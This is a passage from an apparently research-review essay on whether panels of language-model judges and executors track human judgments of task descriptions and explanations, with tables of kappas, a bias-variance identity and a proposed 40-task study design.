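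On the instruction-induction tasks, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. These percentages are BERTScore similarities between the instructions the models wrote, not the share of instructions that matched. The people in the study didn't rate these instructions.

The increase to 62% came from reasoning that several models wrote together, one sentence at a time:

1. Two or more models, the generators, each propose candidates for the next sentence, with at most 15 tokens per candidate.
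2. Another model, the evaluator, picks the candidate that it finds least surprising, meaning the one to which it assigns the highest probability per token.
3. The chosen sentence joins the text, and the generators continue from there until one of them signals the end or the text reaches its maximum length.

This *sentence-level ensemble* is meant to produce reasoning that depends less on one model's habits. A similar procedure could write task descriptions, though a predictable sentence may still be wrong.

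In the human evaluation, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare each saw five of ten medical problems. They rated the reasoning from four configurations on clarity and ease of following, and rated their confidence that they had understood it. They also ranked the configurations. The table gives the clarity ratings relative to GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, and the average accuracy of the five models when they read reasoning from each source.

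| Who wrote the reasoning | Clarity compared with GPT-OSS (5-point scale) | Accuracy of the five readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 0.39 |
| QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, with DAPO-Qwen-32B as evaluator | +0.31 | 0.38 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | +1.16 | 0.38 |
| QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, with GPT-OSS-20B as evaluator | +1.58 | 0.40 |

Pal and colleagues found that the ratings followed agreement between models more closely than accuracy, but they advise caution because they tested only four configurations. Even if agreement were unrelated to the ratings, both would rank four configurations in the same order one time in 24. Accuracy also differed by only two percentage points across the configurations, so it had little chance of predicting the ratings.

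The four configurations amount to two groups, because people disliked both texts that GPT-OSS helped write and liked the two that it didn't. Agreement between models was also lower when GPT-OSS wrote than when it only chose among sentences. Some trait of GPT-OSS's writing could therefore explain the whole pattern, even if agreement and clarity aren't linked in general.

The significance tests are also hard to interpret. Fifteen people with five problems each would provide 75 pairs of ratings per comparison, but the table of tests reports 375. If each rating was counted five times, the differences are much less statistically significant than reported. The table also shows significant differences in clarity, ease and confidence between the two best-liked configurations, but another test in the same paper finds none.

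The readers weren't very independent of the writers. All the writers also served as readers, and pairs of readers agreed more when one of them had written the reasoning. At least three of the five models derive from Alibaba's Qwen models. A panel for task descriptions should avoid both kinds of overlap.

Agreement is also a poor substitute for correctness. GPT-OSS solved 45% of the medical problems with no reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model with rewards for correct answers. Agreement among models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy went from 30% to 29%. That is a good reason to use execution accuracy, which compares outputs with fixed answers, instead of agreement between executors.

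The study tested only how clear the reasoning seemed to participants, not whether it was correct. They also didn't use the reasoning to solve problems, because most lacked the medical knowledge.

### When ratings and use diverge

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared ratings of explanations with how people used them to predict a model's answers. People read a model's answer to a question and its explanation, then inferred how the model would answer related questions. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

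An explanation's *precision* is the share of predictions people make from it that match the model's real answers. Other people rated how plausible the explanations were. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between plausibility and precision across four explanations for each question. The average over all questions was 0.021, so the ratings were almost no help in identifying which explanation would lead to correct predictions.

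Part of the reason is noise, since each explanation had at most ten related questions and readers could infer an answer to only some of them. But people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.376, so the ratings weren't just noise. The gap is probably smaller for task descriptions, because the right answers to a task don't depend on how any model behaves. A sensible explanation can still mislead if the model doesn't act on it. Even so, the result is a reason not to use clarity ratings as the only human standard.

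The same study tested whether models could replace the human readers. It measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two readers who agree 90% of the time when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.8.

| Pair of readers | Yes/no questions | Choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|
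| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5 did much worse, especially on the second task. This is good evidence that a capable model can sometimes substitute for a human reader, but it doesn't show that a panel is better. Adding GPT-3.5 with equal weight could easily have reduced the agreement with people. Both models were simulators. People also didn't agree much with one another on the second task, so a kappa of 0.296 is a low standard to meet.

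### Panels of judges and the best single judge

The favourable case for panels began with Verga and colleagues, whose judges were Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, people decided whether a model's answer contained the reference answer, and the panel's majority verdict tried to match them. These are the kappas with the human verdicts:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotPotQA |
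|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small judges | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was reasoning too much about a simple matching task. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of its gap with the panel. The panel's lead over its own members was much smaller, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotPotQA.

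A second test compared chatbot rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.917 with the human scores, compared with 0.883 for its best members. The votes measure which replies users prefer, not whether the replies are correct.

A panel should have to beat its best member, because beating the average member is almost automatic. Suppose executor $j$ predicts that people will reach accuracy $f_j$ with a description, the panel mean is $\bar f$, and people really reach $y$. Then

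$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(f_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(f_j - \bar f)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average member's squared error, and the second is the spread among the members, which can't be negative. The panel mean therefore always does at least as well as the average member. If people reach 0.70 and three executors score 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, the panel mean is 0.85. Its squared error is 0.0225, which is lower than the average member's 0.034 but higher than the first executor's, which is zero. This identity doesn't hold exactly for kappas and rank correlations, though averaging usually improves them for similar reasons.

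Picking the best member after seeing the human judgments is unfair in the other direction, since the evaluator wouldn't know in advance which member that is. The fair opponent is the member that did best on *other* tasks. The data from Verga and colleagues make it possible to calculate the panel's lead in kappa against all three opponents:

| Opponent | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotPotQA | Average |
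|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | +0.027 | +0.021 | +0.027 | +0.025 |
| Best member on the other two question sets | +0.014 | +0.012 | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Best member in hindsight | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.006 | +0.004 |

Most of the panel's advantage disappears when the opponent is a well-chosen member. What remains is small enough that it could be chance.

Whether a panel beats a single judge can also depend on which judge it is compared with. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and clearly beat the panel there. On MNLI, the best judge was Qwen3-32B, and Claude scored 68.3% to the panel's 72.0%. Someone who had chosen Claude for its SNLI results would therefore have done better with the panel on MNLI, even though the two datasets pose the same kind of question. The study's conclusion that the best judge matches or beats the panel holds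 only if the best judge is picked after the results on each dataset are known.

In more recent results, a panel and the best single judge nearly tied. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences between chatbot replies that contain advertising, with ties allowed. In two held-out tests, a majority vote of eight judges matched 47.87% and 50.43% of the human choices, while the best single judge matched 48.14% and 50.32%. The best judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro in one test and GPT-5.4 in the other, so a panel would at least have saved an evaluator from having to choose between judges. A small Qwen model trained on human preferences reached 50.54% and 55.76%, so in the second test, training on human data helped far more than pooling judges.

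*M-GATE* (2026) reports a better result for a panel. The average rating from three judges correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the average from three people, and the correlation was as high for languages with little training data as for widely used ones. But averaging reduces the noise in both the judges' and the people's ratings, which raises the correlation even if the panel has no advantage over a single good judge. Measuring any advantage would require comparing each judge's ratings with the same human averages.

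### How many people a panel is worth

People often disagree about a text, and a majority verdict hides that disagreement. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested whether the models' votes reproduce this disagreement. They gave 32 recent models from ten companies 1,000 items from each of the three inference datasets that Kohli used. Each item had labels from 100 people.

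For item $i$, let $h_i$ be the shares of people who chose each label and $\bar p_i$ the corresponding shares of the judges' votes. The panel's error is the squared distance between the two. A single randomly drawn human label has an expected squared distance of $1-\lVert h_i\rVert^2$ from $h_i$, and averaging $m$ such labels divides it by $m$. The number of human labels with the same error as the panel is therefore

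$$\nu = \frac{\sum_i \big(1-\lVert h_i\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_i \lVert \bar p_i-h_i\rVert^2}$$

Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, while all 32 judges choose the first. The judges are right by the usual standard, since they picked the majority label. Their squared distance from the human shares is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The squared distance for one random person averages 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. The panel therefore matches the human shares only about as well as 0.54/0.26 ≈ 2.1 random people would, because its votes show none of the disagreement among people.

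On the real data, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.30 human labels on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.45 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these values only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66. On a set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, a somewhat different panel of 32 was equivalent to 1.49 labels. When Li and colleagues measured the diversity of the errors instead, the panels on the first three datasets appeared to be equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. A panel can therefore make varied errors without getting much closer to the human distribution.

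An ambiguous task description presents the same problem. Suppose 60% of people read "Reverse the input" as an instruction to reverse the letters, and 40% as an instruction to reverse the meaning. If all the panel's executors reverse the letters, its score reflects only the majority reading. On the antonym task, the panel would score the description near zero, while people would average about 40%.

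Choosing the judges carefully helped more than adding others. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them to increase diversity without losing accuracy. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and equivalent to 11% to 33% more human labels. The new judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy and replaced judges ranked between first and sixth. The strongest judges were too similar, which supports including competent weaker models.

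However, the researchers selected and tested these panels on the same items, after examining between 3,645 and 6,475 candidate panels per case. On 1,000 items, an increase of 0.1 points is one item, so the smallest gains in accuracy are negligible. The larger gains in agreement with the human distribution are more convincing, but they also need to be tested on new items.

### The missing study

A direct test needs several descriptions of each task and all three human standards. One possible design uses 40 tasks with eight descriptions each:

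- the gold description and an accurate but technical version of it
- three descriptions from different inducers
- one ambiguous description
- two subtly wrong ones, such as "Add 's' to the end of each word"

The set needs subtly wrong descriptions because any competent executor could rank a set of only accurate and useless texts, leaving a panel no room to improve. They also test whether the measures work at all. Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran a check of this kind by forcing models to explain answers they hadn't chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

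Different people should apply each standard, because someone who has just struggled with a task may rate its description differently:

1. Experts who know the rule mark each description as correct or incorrect.
2. Independent raters see only the description and rate its clarity from 1 to 5.
3. A third group carries out the task on new inputs, with no examples and no feedback. Each person sees only one description of a task, since otherwise they could learn it from another version.

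If ten people try each description on five inputs, the study needs 3,200 short sessions, or 160 people who each do 20. A few more people should try the inputs with no description, because people can guess a task just as executors can.

Before anyone sees the human results, the researchers fix the panel and its inputs and define the panel's score as the mean of the corrected scores. Each single executor gets as many calls as the whole panel. For clarity and use, they calculate the rank correlation between scores and human results within each task. Correctness has only two values, so a simpler measure is the share of pairs in which the correct description scores higher than the incorrect one, counting ties as half.

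Pooling all the tasks would give a misleadingly high correlation, as this invented example shows:

| Task | Description | Panel score | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The correlation over all four rows is 0.99, but the panel ranks the descriptions in the wrong order on both tasks. Averages can also hide disagreement in real data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's and judges' ratings of traits such as deference in models' replies. The correlations were between 0.14 and 0.60 for single replies, and the ratings agreed substantially better when averaged over each model's replies.

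Let $\rho_t^{P}$ be the panel's rank correlation with the human results on task $t$, and $\rho_t^{B}$ that of the member with the highest average correlation on the other 39 tasks. The main result is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{t=1}^{40}\big(\rho_t^{P}-\rho_t^{B}\big)$$

The researchers estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping over tasks instead of individual descriptions, because descriptions of the same task share its inputs and difficulty. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is only a guess, the standard error is about 0.05, and the study would detect a true advantage of 0.13 about four times out of five. With 12 tasks, the advantage would have to be about 0.24 to be detected as often.

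Noise in the human results limits how strongly any panel's scores can correlate with them. To estimate this limit, researchers can split the people who tried each description into two groups and correlate the groups' results. If that correlation is 0.5, the reliability of the full group's results is 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and even a perfect panel's scores would correlate with them at only about √0.67, or 0.82.

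A rank correlation also ignores whether scores are too high or too low overall. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with human annotators on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but nine of them fell short when their agreement with people, measured by kappa, was compared with agreement between people. Scores that are too high or too low overall do no harm when an evaluator compares descriptions, but they matter if someone reads a panel score of 0.80 as a forecast that people will get 80% right. The study should therefore also report the average gap between panel and human scores.

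The last comparison uses no model. It ranks the descriptions by word count, using the other tasks to decide whether longer or shorter counts as better. Longer reasoning traces were more useful to weak readers, as described earlier, and longer descriptions may likewise include more of the details that both people and executors need. If word count agrees with human judgments as well as the panel's scores do, the panel's correlation is weak evidence that it detects anything besides length. The researchers should then compare descriptions of similar length, especially each gold description with a subtly wrong version that differs by only a word or two.
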